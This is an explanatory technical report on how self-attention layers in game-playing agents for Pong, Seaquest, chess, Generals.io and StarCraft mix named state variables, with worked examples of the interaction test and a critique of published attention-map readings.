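# How self-attention in game-playing agents combines state variables into compound features

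## State variables, self-attention and three meanings of "compound feature"

Self-attention is a neural network operation that replaces each part of an input with a weighted sum over all the parts, using weights that the network computes afresh for every input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation system built around this operation, and researchers have since used self-attention in programs that play Atari games, chess and the online strategy game Generals.io. A table of the weights shows which parts of the game a network blends at a given moment, such as the ball and the paddle, or a submarine's depth and its remaining oxygen. Determining whether the network then represents the two jointly, as a compound feature, is harder than the table suggests, partly because some meanings of "compound feature" make much stronger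 claims than others.

### Agents and state variables

At every step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which it learns from. In Pong, Atari's table tennis game, two paddles slide up and down at opposite edges of the screen. The agent controls one of them and gets a reward of +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and −1 when the ball passes its own.

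The agent has two outputs. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action. Its *value function* gives the reward it expects from here on, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s], where G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here s is the state of the game, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. If the ball is about to slip past the agent's paddle, the value is low whatever action the agent takes next. The policy starts out as raw scores called *logits*, one per action, which a last step turns into probabilities.

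A *state variable* is one quantity that describes the game at a given moment. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) uses commented disassemblies of the code of 22 Atari games to identify which of the console's 128 bytes of memory holds each variable. For Pong it lists six variables: the ball's horizontal position (ball x) and height (ball y), the heights of the agent's paddle (player y) and the enemy paddle (enemy y), and the two scores. The four position variables describe most of the game. A single snapshot doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so agents usually receive several successive ones.

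### What attention operates on

Self-attention takes a list of vectors, called *tokens*, as input, and the designer decides what each token represents. For the Atari agents in *Attention or memory* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2020), a token is one named variable at one time step. The list for Pong has eight variables because it includes the paddles' horizontal positions, so four time steps give 32 tokens. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) treats the game map as an image and cuts it into patches of 3 × 3 cells, with one token per patch. Two more tokens carry the recent history of the opponent's total army and land. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one token for each of the 64 squares on the chessboard. Each token records which piece is on its square now and which piece was there in up to seven earlier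 positions.

This choice determines what an attention map can show. Each cell of the Generals.io map has 38 numbers (army sizes, ownership, what the agent last saw there), so a nine-cell patch holds 342, which the network combines into a single vector before attention. Two neighbouring armies may never appear as a pair in the attention map, because they are inside the same token. When each named variable has its own token, any combination of two variables has to form in the attention layers or after them.

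Each token also needs an *address*, which identifies the variable or square, alongside its *content*, the current value. Self-attention ignores the order of its inputs, so without addresses the network could not distinguish a ball at height 80 from an enemy paddle at height 80. Vaswani and colleagues add the address to the token's vector as a "positional encoding", while other designs append it.

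### One head, step by step

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes that token's query and computes the dot product with the key of every token in the list. A large dot product means that the query and the key point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new vector is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

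output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a query or key. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. As Vaswani and colleagues explain, the dot product of two random vectors with components of variance 1 has variance d, and large scores push softmax into a region where learning nearly stops. (The value vector has nothing to do with the value function. The clash of names is an accident of history.)

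The weights form the *attention map*, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token. Here is an invented one for Pong:

| Receiving token | ball x | ball y | player y | enemy y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball x | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ball y | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| player y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| enemy y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row sums to one. Softmax produces the second row from the scores 0, 2, 2 and 0 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Columns need not sum to one, and a high total, such as the 1.67 under player y, marks a variable that feeds into many outputs. The table describes a single input. When the ball moves, the queries and keys change, and the weights may change too.

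For a chess position the full map has 4,096 entries, so researchers usually show one row at a time. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) picks a querying square and colours the other squares by attention weight. In one example, the querying square c1 holds a white rook, and the attention points to a pinned black knight on c5.

Row labels can mislead. The row "ball y" above produces a vector that contains as much of player y as of ball y, and Bramlage and Cortese (2021), in *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, remark that a row label in their agent is only a memory address for the result. A standard transformer also adds each token's old vector to the output of the attention step, so a token keeps its own content even with no weight on itself. This may be why tokens in the chess network of *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* rarely attend to themselves.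 The addition also means that a row with all its weight on one other token still ends up as a blend of the receiving token and the source token.

### Heads, layers and the step after attention

A *head* is one such operation with its own matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. The Atari agents in the 2021 paper have two layers of four heads, so each input produces eight maps. The Generals.io agent has seven layers of eight heads, so each input produces 56 maps.

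After attention comes a feed-forward step, which in the original transformer is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The network applies the feed-forward layer to every token separately, with the same weights W and offsets b. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention in language models as moving information between positions, and feed-forward layers as processing it within a position. The max in the formula replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a token that holds the sum of two variables would still hold only a sum after any number of matrix multiplications.

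From the second layer on, attention combines tokens that are already mixtures of state variables. A column labeled "ball y" in a late layer's attention map may therefore represent more than the ball's height, which makes the map harder to interpret in terms of the game.

### Selection, and three things it is not

The simplest use of attention is *selection*, where nearly all the weight goes to one variable, as in the first row of the table. Reinforcement-learning researchers wanted attention to select variables well before they wanted it to combine them. *Selective particle attention* says the usual method of selection is to multiply each feature by a number between 0 and 1. It considers self-attention poorly suited to selection because its main strength is relating parts of the input to one another.

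*Shared attention* means that two or more variables receive large weights from the same head, as when a head in Pong puts large weights on both ball y and player y. The term describes only the attention map. In the table, ball x and player y both get weights of 0.97, but in different rows, so neither row combines the two much. A large weight can also fall on a value vector close to zero, which then contributes almost nothing.

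A *mixture* requires the vectors of several variables to end up in one sum. The second row of the table does this with ball y and player y, provided their value vectors are of reasonable size. Bramlage and Cortese introduced the term "weighted compound feature" in 2020 for this weighted sum, which their agent passes on to the policy and the value function. By that definition, every self-attention head produces compound features, because softmax never outputs a weight of exactly zero and each output vector therefore mixes all the variables. The only open questions are which variables dominate the mixture and whether later layers use them.

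A mixture can be enough for good play. Suppose the logit for "up" is w · (ball y − player y), with heights measured from the bottom of the screen and w a positive constant. This agent chases the ball, but its logit still just adds a separate contribution from each variable. If the ball rises by 10 units, the logit rises by 10w wherever the paddle is, even though the vertical distance in brackets looks relational. Bramlage and Cortese note that a linear rule of this type wins a majority of Pong matches, so success at Pong is weak evidence for anything beyond a sum.

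In a *conjunction*, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Take the same logit and let ball x matter as well. While the ball is at the far side of the screen, moving it from level with the paddle to well above it raises the logit for "up" by 0.1. When the ball is about to arrive, the same move raises it by 2. No sum of a ball-x part and a ball-y part can behave like that. For any function f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), the double difference

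f(x′, y′) − f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) + f(x, y)

is zero, and here it is 1.9. The calculation should use logits, because the final conversion to probabilities bends the numbers and would make even a plain sum look like an interaction. Bramlage and Cortese have an everyday case of a conjunction: to someone crossing a road, the speed of a car matters if the car is approaching and hardly at all if it is driving away.

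Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. Two variables can share a head's attention without entering the same sum, and they can enter the same sum without interacting. The ordering has one exception. Attention weights depend on the content of the tokens, so one variable can control how much weight another gets, and this can produce a conjunction without two large terms in any row.

Some game-playing programs also contain conjunctions written by hand, which show what a network would have to build for itself. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes an agent that learned a linear function of the 1,024 bits of Atari memory. Its input also included the logical AND of every pair of bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, so that it could use relations between memory values. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) describes Pong with ready-made relations such as more-y(ball,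 enemy) and in-contact(ball, enemy). The compound features in these programs are explicit, but in an attention network they would be unlabeled among the learned weights, and someone would have to search for them.

### What the networks learned from

The networks in this literature were trained in different ways, which limits how far a finding about one of them applies to agents. The Atari agents learned from game reward. The Generals.io agent started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Monroe and colleagues trained their chess networks by imitation. One of them, Leela-CF, learned to reproduce the moves and results of games that an earlier chess engine had played against itself, so its training data did come from reinforcement learning. Maia-3 learned from blitz games between people on Lichess.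 It predicts the human's move from the position and both players' ratings, and it is right 57.1% of the time.

Maia-3 has a policy and a value output like the others, and it can play chess. But its policy predicts what a person would do, mistakes included, and its value output predicts how a game between people will end. If Maia-3 contains a conjunction, it is probably because the conjunction helps to predict people. That would show that a network of this design can form one, but not whether training for reward would produce the same result. This limit applies to *when does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, which analyzes Maia-3.

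This report starts with the algebra of attention, which determines what combinations a head can form. It then covers attention maps, first over named variables and then over image regions and board squares. By themselves, these maps establish only shared attention. Researchers have also trained agents with and without the ability to combine variables and compared their scores. In other experiments, they remove a head's output (ablation) or alter the input of a trained network and measure how the policy changes. The work on knight forks in Maia-3 addresses conjunction directly, since a fork is two attacks by one piece and the network might represent it as one feature or as two. The most recent approach splits heads into smaller units because researchers suspect that a single head does several unrelated jobs.

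## What the mathematics of attention says about combining variables

Bramlage and Cortese built their Atari agent by extending attention-weighted reinforcement learning, a model of how people learn which features of a scene predict reward. The mathematics of this extension shows which combinations of variables attention itself produces and which require other parts of the network.

### One weight per feature

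Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, asked 25 people to choose repeatedly among three pictures, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game, only one of these dimensions mattered. If it was tools, choosing the picture with the wrench might earn a reward 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others 25%. Participants had 25 trials to find this out. While they played, the researchers used eye tracking and brain scans to measure their attention to each dimension, then turned the measurements into three weights that add up to one.

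Their model of the choices has a value function, a prediction error and a learning rule:

V(S) = Σ_f φ(f) v(f, S)

δ = r − V(S)

v(f, S) ← v(f, S) + α φ(f) δ

Here S is a picture, v(f, S) is the learned value of its feature f, φ(f) is the attention weight, r is the reward and α is a learning rate. Suppose the wrench has a value of 0.6, the face beside it 0.2 and the landmark 0.1, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The picture's value is the weighted sum, 0.51. If choosing it gives a reward of 1, the error is 0.49, and with α = 0.5 the wrench's value rises by 0.196 and the face's by 0.025. So attention affects both the choice and what the person learns from it. Leong and colleagues compared four versions of the model, which used the measured attention weights in the value function, the learning rule, both or neither. The version with attention in both places predicted choices best for 21 of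 the 25 people.

The value is a sum with one term per feature. The weights change from trial to trial, and *Modulation of feature attention by reward prediction error explains value learning behavior*, a 2026 preprint, reports that a model in which attention inverts its focus after a disappointing outcome explains learning best. But within a trial the same three weights apply to every picture, so a wrench adds the same amount whatever face appears with it. That was enough for this task because a single feature determined the odds of a reward. If the wrench had earned a reward only next to one particular face, the model could not have given the right expected rewards.

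### From selecting to mixing

To turn this into a network, Bramlage and Cortese replace the learned value of feature i with W_i S_i, where S_i is the variable's vector and W_i is a set of trainable weights. They replace φ(i) with the dot product of a query and a key that belong to the same variable:

V(S) = Σ_i ⟨q(i), k(i)⟩ W_i S_i

If self-attention sets every entry of the attention map to zero except those on the diagonal, the agent can scale each variable but can't combine two of them. An ordinary softmax would be useless here, because each row has only one permitted entry, which would get a weight of 1 whatever its score. The agent therefore has to use the raw dot products as weights, or apply softmax along the diagonal so that raising one variable's weight lowers the others.

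Gradient descent on the squared error ½δ² changes each feature's value in proportion to φδ. This matches the human learning rule above, so nobody has to program that rule into the network. The same gradient also trains the queries and keys, so the network learns where to attend.

The general version lets each row sum over all the variables:

V(S) = Σ_i W_i ( Σ_j ⟨q(i), k(j)⟩ e(S_j) )

The vector e(S_j) is what most papers call the value vector. Bramlage and Cortese motivate this step with their road-crossing example, in which a car's speed matters only if the car is approaching. Oddly, the formula can't handle that example. Write a_ij for the dot product and change the order of the sums:

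V(S) = Σ_j ( Σ_i a_ij W_i ) e(S_j)

For each variable j, the bracket is a fixed set of numbers. The value is still a sum with one term per variable, so a given speed adds the same amount whichever way the car is driving. With a linear output like this one, mixing doesn't let the agent compute any function it couldn't already compute by selecting.

This is because the queries and keys in the formula depend only on i and j, the addresses of the variables. Bramlage and Cortese chose this form because it is closer to the human model, and they note that most applications use content as well as addresses. Their main agent also uses both, stacks two attention layers, and puts a fully connected layer after them. Any conjunction in the trained agent, and any score advantage that depends on one, must come from these additions.

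### One row averages, two rows can subtract

Mixing still affects what later layers receive, because different game states can produce the same output. In a simple case, the attention weights are fixed, each variable is a single number, and the same linear value map applies to all of them (here it leaves the numbers unchanged). If the ball's y is 0.7 and the paddle's y is 0.4, a row with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58. A ball at 0.5 and a paddle at 0.7 give 0.30 + 0.28, which is also 0.58. The ball is above the paddle in the first case and below it in the second, so an agent that received only this output would have no basis for choosing which way to move.

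A second row with different weights settles it:

| | ball y 0.7, player y 0.4 | ball y 0.5, player y 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Row with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Row with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 × (upper row − lower row) | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The last line is the gap between ball and paddle, with the correct sign. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a row can only produce an average, which lies between its smallest and largest inputs. A later layer has to supply the minus sign. The two rows also need to differ clearly. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 in one row and 0.49 and 0.51 in the other, the later layer would have to multiply the difference by 50, which would also amplify any noise.

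Appending an address to each token lets the blended vector carry information about which variables went in and in what proportions, but still not about which value belonged to which variable. This is because the value map is linear, so the address adds its own term to the output and leaves the coefficient on the content unchanged.

Two heads in the same layer can subtract player y from ball y. One head selects ball y, the other selects player y and reverses its sign through its value map, and the output matrix adds the results. Each head's attention map would then show only which variable that head selects, even though the layer computes the difference between the two.

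The same arithmetic applies to velocity. Bramlage and Cortese interpret a head that mixes one variable over several time steps as capturing speed and direction. Suppose ball x was 0.46 a frame ago and is 0.50 now. A row with weights of 0.6 on the present and 0.4 on the past gives 0.484, the same value it would give for a ball standing still at 0.484. A single row therefore holds a smoothed position. A second row with the weights swapped gives 0.476. Subtracting this from 0.484 and multiplying by five gives 0.04, the distance the ball moved. An attention map with weight on two successive frames is therefore compatible with a velocity signal, but it doesn't establish that the agent has one.

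### Where a conjunction can arise

The gap and the velocity are both plain sums, with a minus sign in them. The double difference from the previous section tests for anything more. With a low and a high value of each variable, written as 0 and 1, it becomes

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For road crossing, let the first number be speed (1 for fast) and the second direction (1 for approaching), and let f be the logit for waiting at the kerb. Three small networks give these results:

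| | Fixed weights, linear output | Weights that depend on content | Fixed weights, then a nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, approaching | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Fast, driving away | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Slow, approaching | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, driving away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |

In the middle column, the direction token is the receiving token. Its query depends on its content, so its score with the speed token is 4 if the car is approaching and −4 if it is driving away. Its score with itself is 0, and its value vector is also 0. Softmax then puts a weight of 0.98 on speed in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Direction therefore acts as a gate on speed, but one could see this only by comparing attention maps across inputs.

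In the right-hand column, attention always gives each variable a weight of 0.5, and the conjunction forms entirely in a later layer, which computes max(0, 2m − 1) from the mixture m. The attention map is therefore the same for all four cars and shows only how the variables are mixed.

Softmax is also a source of interactions that have nothing to do with the game. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, split the source tokens into two groups, w₁ and w₂, and write a head's output for a fixed query as

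(α(w₁) + β(w₂) + γ) / (λ(w₁) + μ(w₂) + ν)

The numerator and denominator are both plain sums over the groups, so tokens from different groups affect one another only through the division. The division alone can produce a nonzero result on the interaction test. For example, suppose two source tokens have value vectors equal to their contents, a token with content 1 gets three times as much attention as a token with content 0, and the constants for the receiving token are left out. The outputs for contents (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are then 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 = −0.5. A nonzero result should therefore be checked to see whether its sign and size make sense for the task.

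A zero result also has limits, because it may hold only for the values tested. The function max(0, x + y − 1) has a strong interaction when x and y are tested at 0 and 1, but none when they are tested at 0 and 0.4, where the function is always zero. Test values should come from game situations where the variables are likely to interact. In Pong, "the ball is level with the paddle" is a compound feature that is true at (1,1) and (0,0) and false at the other two points, which gives an interaction of 2. An agent can chase the ball without this feature, but one that fires when a target is lined up probably needs something like it.

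### What a weight leaves out

If u is the direction along which a later linear step reads a row's output, the contribution of token j is

a_ij (v_j · u)

The attention map contains only the weights a_ij. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes at most 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 can contribute 0.5. A vector at right angles to u contributes nothing, and one that points against u lowers the logit. Two variables with equal weights may therefore move an action's logit in opposite directions. Bramlage and Cortese (2020) were careful to write that a high attention score "potentially" gives a feature more impact on the policy and value function.

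*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) proves a related result for linear self-attention, a simplified form without the softmax. What such a layer computes depends on both its scores and its value map, so two layers with different scores can compute exactly the same function if their value maps compensate for the difference. For example, doubling the scores and halving the value vectors leaves the output unchanged.

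How sharply a head selects depends on the spread of its scores. The usual way to control this is a temperature T, which divides every score before softmax. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

| T | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature, attention puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring variable, unless two variables tie for the highest score. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0 at T = 0.25 give the two tied variables weights of almost exactly 0.5 each. Bramlage and Cortese suggest using low temperatures to make attention heads sparser, which might make them easier to interpret. They note that the agent could still mix variables if it weighted them equally, but they leave the effect on learning to future work.

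However, training can change the effective temperature even when the designer fixes T. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the query or key matrix can absorb the constant that scales the scores, so the constant does not affect which functions the network can represent. If training doubles every query in a head, the effect is the same as halving T. Each head can therefore learn its own temperature, and a sharp attention map may result from large queries as much as from the value of T set in the code.

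Sharp selection doesn't rule out conjunctions either, since the gate in the road-crossing example works best when it is nearly all or nothing. But at low temperature, a head loses the ability to pass on several variables with unequal scores in one row.

### What one layer can represent

Recent theory gives a fairly clear picture for pairs of tokens. Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that one layer of linear self-attention can represent any function of the form

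y_i = Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) w(x_j)

exactly, where f measures how strongly token j affects token i. Each term can be a full conjunction of the two. One of their examples is a value function. Circular agents of radius R move to the right across a grid that wraps round from top to bottom, and each agent loses a point for every other agent it collides with. Its value is minus the number of agents whose vertical distance from it is at most 2R. The researchers trained a single layer on groups of 20 agents, and its error was around 10⁻⁷ on groups of between 2 and 40.

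The result depends on how the positions enter the network. The theorem requires vectors with as many dimensions as there are possible states (360 positions in this experiment), so that the scores can act as a lookup table for every pair. If a height enters as a single number next to an address, the score is only the sum of a constant, a term for each height and a term for their product. For a given ball height, the score can rise or fall steadily with the paddle's height, but it can't peak where the two heights are equal. For it to peak there, an earlier layer would have to expand the number first.

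For three or more tokens, the results are mostly negative. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes a function of variables that are +1 or −1 as a sum of products, and defines the order of an interaction as the number of variables in the largest product: 1 for a plain sum, 2 for pairwise interactions. (For two such variables, the four-point test gives four times the coefficient on their product.) The paper describes a softmax layer as limited to order 2. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the denominator in softmax depends on all the tokens. With a third token in the earlier softmax example, the corresponding three-way difference is about 0.23, whereas a function of order 2 would give zero.

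In Match3, one of the standard tasks, the network has to decide for each number in a list whether two others bring the total to zero, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Xu and colleagues prove that a single attention layer can't do this for long lists unless its width, number of heads or numerical precision grows with the length of the list. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that even unlimited precision doesn't help, and that adding a feed-forward step after the attention doesn't help unless that step or the attention layer also grows.

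Looking something up in two stages is also hard for one layer. *Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) gives the example of working out which country Sam lives in from a text that places Sam in Toronto and Toronto in Canada. A chess equivalent would be to find the piece that pins a knight, and then find what defends that piece. One standard layer would need almost as many heads as there are items to look up. Chakrabarti and colleagues propose a form of attention that does both lookups with one head, but an ordinary network can use a second layer instead, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues note.

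These limits are little evidence against game-playing agents' ability to combine variables, because they describe what happens as the number of tokens grows without bound, whereas these agents use a small, fixed number of tokens and more than one layer. Xu and colleagues say that their bound rules nothing out at the 12 tokens used in their experiments. In those experiments, a complete transformer block with 1,922 parameters still failed to learn products of more than two hidden variables. They attribute this partly to attention's tendency to learn simpler functions first. That tendency may matter more for a trained agent than the theorems do.

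Some three-way patterns are also easier than Match3. In a knight fork, both attacks are pairwise relations with the knight's token. One attention row can add them up, and the feed-forward step can check whether the total is more than one. A network could therefore detect the fork without any three-way operation in its attention.

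## Attention maps over named game variables

Attention can combine variables in many ways, and finding out which combinations training produces requires studying a trained agent. The Atari agents of Bramlage and Cortese are convenient to study because every column of their attention maps has a name, such as "ball y" or "oxygen". When the columns are image patches, a researcher first has to work out what each patch contains.

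### The agent and its training

The variables come from AtariARI, an interface that Anand and colleagues built to read them from the console's memory. Each is a single byte, a whole number from 0 to 255. Four time steps produce 32 tokens in Pong, 40 in DemonAttack, 140 in Breakout and 164 in Asteroids. Each token has an index that identifies it. The program shuffles the order of the variables at the start of a training run and then keeps it fixed, so neighbouring columns in a map may be unrelated.

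The two attention layers feed into fully connected layers, in which every output can depend on every input. These compute the policy and the value function. Bramlage and Cortese trained the whole network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they bring more reward than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each run lasted ten million steps.

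Bramlage and Cortese's 2020 paper covers seven games. Their second paper, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, covers Pong, DemonAttack and Asteroids. They left out Breakout because most of its 35 variables describe the bricks, and an agent can get a perfect score by attending to just the ball and the paddle.

### The 2020 reading

In all seven games, Bramlage and Cortese found no head "committed to selecting only a single feature". Every variable that mattered for the task appeared in a compound.

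The paper's main example is a critical moment in a game of Pong. One head gives large weights to the heights of the player's paddle, the enemy's paddle and the ball, which the paper interprets as possibly lining up a shot. This makes sense, since the agent has to meet the ball and benefits from sending it where the enemy isn't. But a good agent keeps its paddle near the ball's height, so ball y and player y are often similar. A head that passes on only a rough height could take it from either variable or both, and its map might look just like that of a head used to compare heights.

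Another Pong head attends to ball x and enemy y. Bramlage and Cortese call this curious, because the head by itself doesn't locate the ball. They suggest it may indicate a promising direction to shoot in if the ball is close. That condition would make the feature a conjunction, so the enemy's height should matter when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, and much less when it is at the far side. Two large weights in one map can't establish this; that would take the double-difference test on ball x and enemy y.

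In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent "periodically" combines player y with the oxygen level, and Bramlage and Cortese conclude that it is aware of how much oxygen it needs to surface. The combination is useful because whether the submarine can still make it depends on the remaining oxygen minus the oxygen needed for the climb. Combining the two variables with the right signs and applying a threshold would be enough to determine this. The attention map is consistent with this calculation, but it would look the same if depth and oxygen contributed separately to the expected reward.

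### Attentive phases

In the Breakout example, the weights are spread widely for much of the game. Once the ball is close enough to the paddle, one head gives much larger weights to ball x, player x and ball y, and its weights on everything else drop sharply. With 140 tokens, an even spread gives each one a weight of about 0.007, so a weight of 0.2 would stand out. Bramlage and Cortese call these periods attentive phases and compare them to "tripwires", a term Mott and colleagues used in 2019 for a similar effect in agents that play from images.

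This is the closest of their examples to a conjunction. Breakout's paddle moves sideways, so ball x and player x determine which way it should go, while ball y determines how urgent the move is. If ball y controls how much weight the other two get, it acts as a gate, like the direction of the car in the road-crossing example. Larger weights on ball x and player x should then make the logits for "left" and "right" more sensitive to the horizontal gap between ball and paddle, but neither paper measures the output to test this.

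The 2021 paper gives some evidence about where the phases come from. Bramlage and Cortese trained one version of the agent whose queries and keys depend only on content, and another where they depend only on addresses. In the content-only version, the maps for Pong fluctuate from one observation to the next, and the ball's position gets attention only when the ball is close to a paddle. In the address-only version, the weights can't respond to the game, so the heads settle on fixed combinations, such as the player's position over several time steps.

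The address-only agent still scored fairly close to the full one. So attentive phases are probably not essential for playing these games well, since later layers can form conjunctions even when the attention weights are fixed.

### The 2021 reading

After training the full agent on the three games, Bramlage and Cortese found two common patterns in its attention maps. The first combines the same variable across time steps, such as the ball's x-coordinate at two successive moments. They report this pattern in all layers and heads and interpret it as a way to capture speed and direction, although a single averaged row can't do that, as the previous section explained. The second combines variables of the same kind within one time step, such as the x-coordinates of two objects. It is equally common, but its weights are rarely as large. Combinations of different kinds of variables, such as a score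 and a position, are less common.

The Seaquest example from 2020 belongs to the rarer type under that classification, because it combines a position with a gauge. The second paper's three games don't include Seaquest, so the two findings don't conflict. Combining different kinds of variables may be more common in games where a gauge matters for survival.

One head in Pong represents almost every input as ball x, because nearly all the rows of its attention map put their weight on that variable, whatever their labels. A standard transformer would add back the vector each token had before attention, but Bramlage and Cortese describe no such step in their agent. This head's output for the "enemy score" row is therefore mostly ball x, and information about the other variables has to pass through the other three heads.

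Bramlage and Cortese conclude that mixing may be necessary for the best performance, but that selection is "the far more common mode" of attention.

They also show maps from the version of the agent that can only select variables, not combine them. These maps highlight most of the variables that matter in Pong too, so a large weight on a relevant variable is weak evidence that the network uses it in a compound. In their tests with distractor variables, the maps distinguished the real game's variables from irrelevant copies, but this is weak evidence of compounds for the same reason.

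### Reconciling the two papers

The two readings appear to disagree. If no head attends to only one variable, selection can hardly be far more common than mixing, and the ball-x head looks like a clear counterexample to the 2020 claim.

Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of a threshold. Every token gets some weight, so someone has to decide how much is enough to count. There is also the choice between counting tokens and counting variables, since ball x now and ball x a moment ago are two tokens but one variable. Here are three invented rows from a Pong map, with the remaining weight spread evenly over the other tokens:

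| Largest weights in the row | One token above 0.5? | One variable above 0.5? | Two variables above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball x now 0.48, ball x one step earlier 0.47 | No | Yes | No |
| ball x 0.70, player x 0.15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ball y 0.35, player y 0.30, enemy y 0.30 | No | No | Yes |

The top row mixes two tokens but selects one variable. The middle row fits both the 2020 paper, because it combines ball x and player x, and the 2021 paper, because it mostly selects ball x. Only the bottom row is a compound by any reasonable standard.

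The 2021 statement also seems to be about strength more than frequency. Bramlage and Cortese say that same-kind mixtures and mixtures over time are equally frequent, then base the statement on the weaker weights of same-kind mixtures. They put it cautiously, as something the behaviour "may suggest".

Timing could explain more of it, because a head might select ball x while the ball is far away and player y when it is close. Each map would then show selection, even though the head doesn't always select the same variable. The attentive phases in Breakout make this plausible. Similarly, a head could select different variables in different rows of a single map.

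Heads like the ball-x one may also appear in only some training runs. The best summary of both papers is probably that weights often concentrate on one variable, frequently over several time steps, with smaller weights on other variables. This is a weaker claim than the one from 2020. A stronger claim would require a count with a stated threshold.

### How much the maps can support

Neither paper gives such a count. For Pong without distractors, Bramlage and Cortese trained ten full agents in 2021, with 80 heads between them. The main figure shows four of these heads, all from one agent that they call representative, so a reader can't tell whether the other nine agents have a ball-x head or how many heads combine ball x and player x. The Pong map in the 2020 paper comes from a single moment.

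The maps in the 2021 figure come from the first layer, a sensible choice for reading labels because each column there still contains one variable at one time step. But the policy depends on the output of the second layer, where the columns already represent mixtures. The claim that mixing over time occurs in all layers is therefore harder to check in the second layer, unless one traces each column back to the original variables.

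The labels cause a more specific problem in Pong. The paddles only move up and down, so their x-coordinates should hardly change. JAXAtari, a reimplementation of Atari games, hardcodes them as 140 for the player and 16 for the enemy. The original game's memory may behave slightly differently, but AtariARI's variable list for Pong is consistent with this. Anand and colleagues drop variables that vary too little, and their list has one position variable for each paddle, while Bramlage and Cortese's agents receive two.

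This affects two of the published examples. In 2020, one Pong head keeps track of player x and enemy x over time, according to Bramlage and Cortese. If both are constant, there is nothing to track. In 2021, their example of same-kind mixing in Pong is ball x with player x. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the constant from JAXAtari, and leaving the value map aside, the result is

0.6 × ball x + 0.4 × 140 = 0.6 × ball x + 56

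which goes up and down with ball x alone. The horizontal distance between ball and paddle contains no information that ball x doesn't already have. The map shows shared attention, and the head does compute a mixture, but it is a compound of two variables in name only.

A constant could still be useful to a head. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with little to pass on can harmlessly put its weight on a token that never changes. If the weight on player x rises when the ball is far away, the constant is scaling down the contribution of the other variables. Plotting that weight against ball x would be a simple test.

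This problem doesn't affect the Pong example with three heights or the Breakout example, where the agent controls the paddle's x-coordinate. But it shows that a pair of variable names can suggest a relation that isn't there. People who know the game chose the names, and they can easily think of a plausible relation between almost any two.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

No study from the past two years appears to repeat this analysis on an agent with one token per named variable. Recent agents usually have one token per object, which combines the object's coordinates before attention begins. An attention map can then show that the agent relates one object to another, but not which of the objects' variables it uses.

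The clearest parallel is in StarCraft, a strategy game where units fight in groups. The agents in *STAIRS-Former* (2026) learned from recorded games. In a battle of three marines against three, each agent has a token for itself, one for each ally and enemy, and two history tokens that summarize the past. In one battle the paper examines, all the agents attend to enemy 2 at step 8 and then quickly eliminate it. By step 12 one agent has died, and the two survivors shift their attention to the history tokens. At step 22 they concentrate on enemy 0, the last enemy left.

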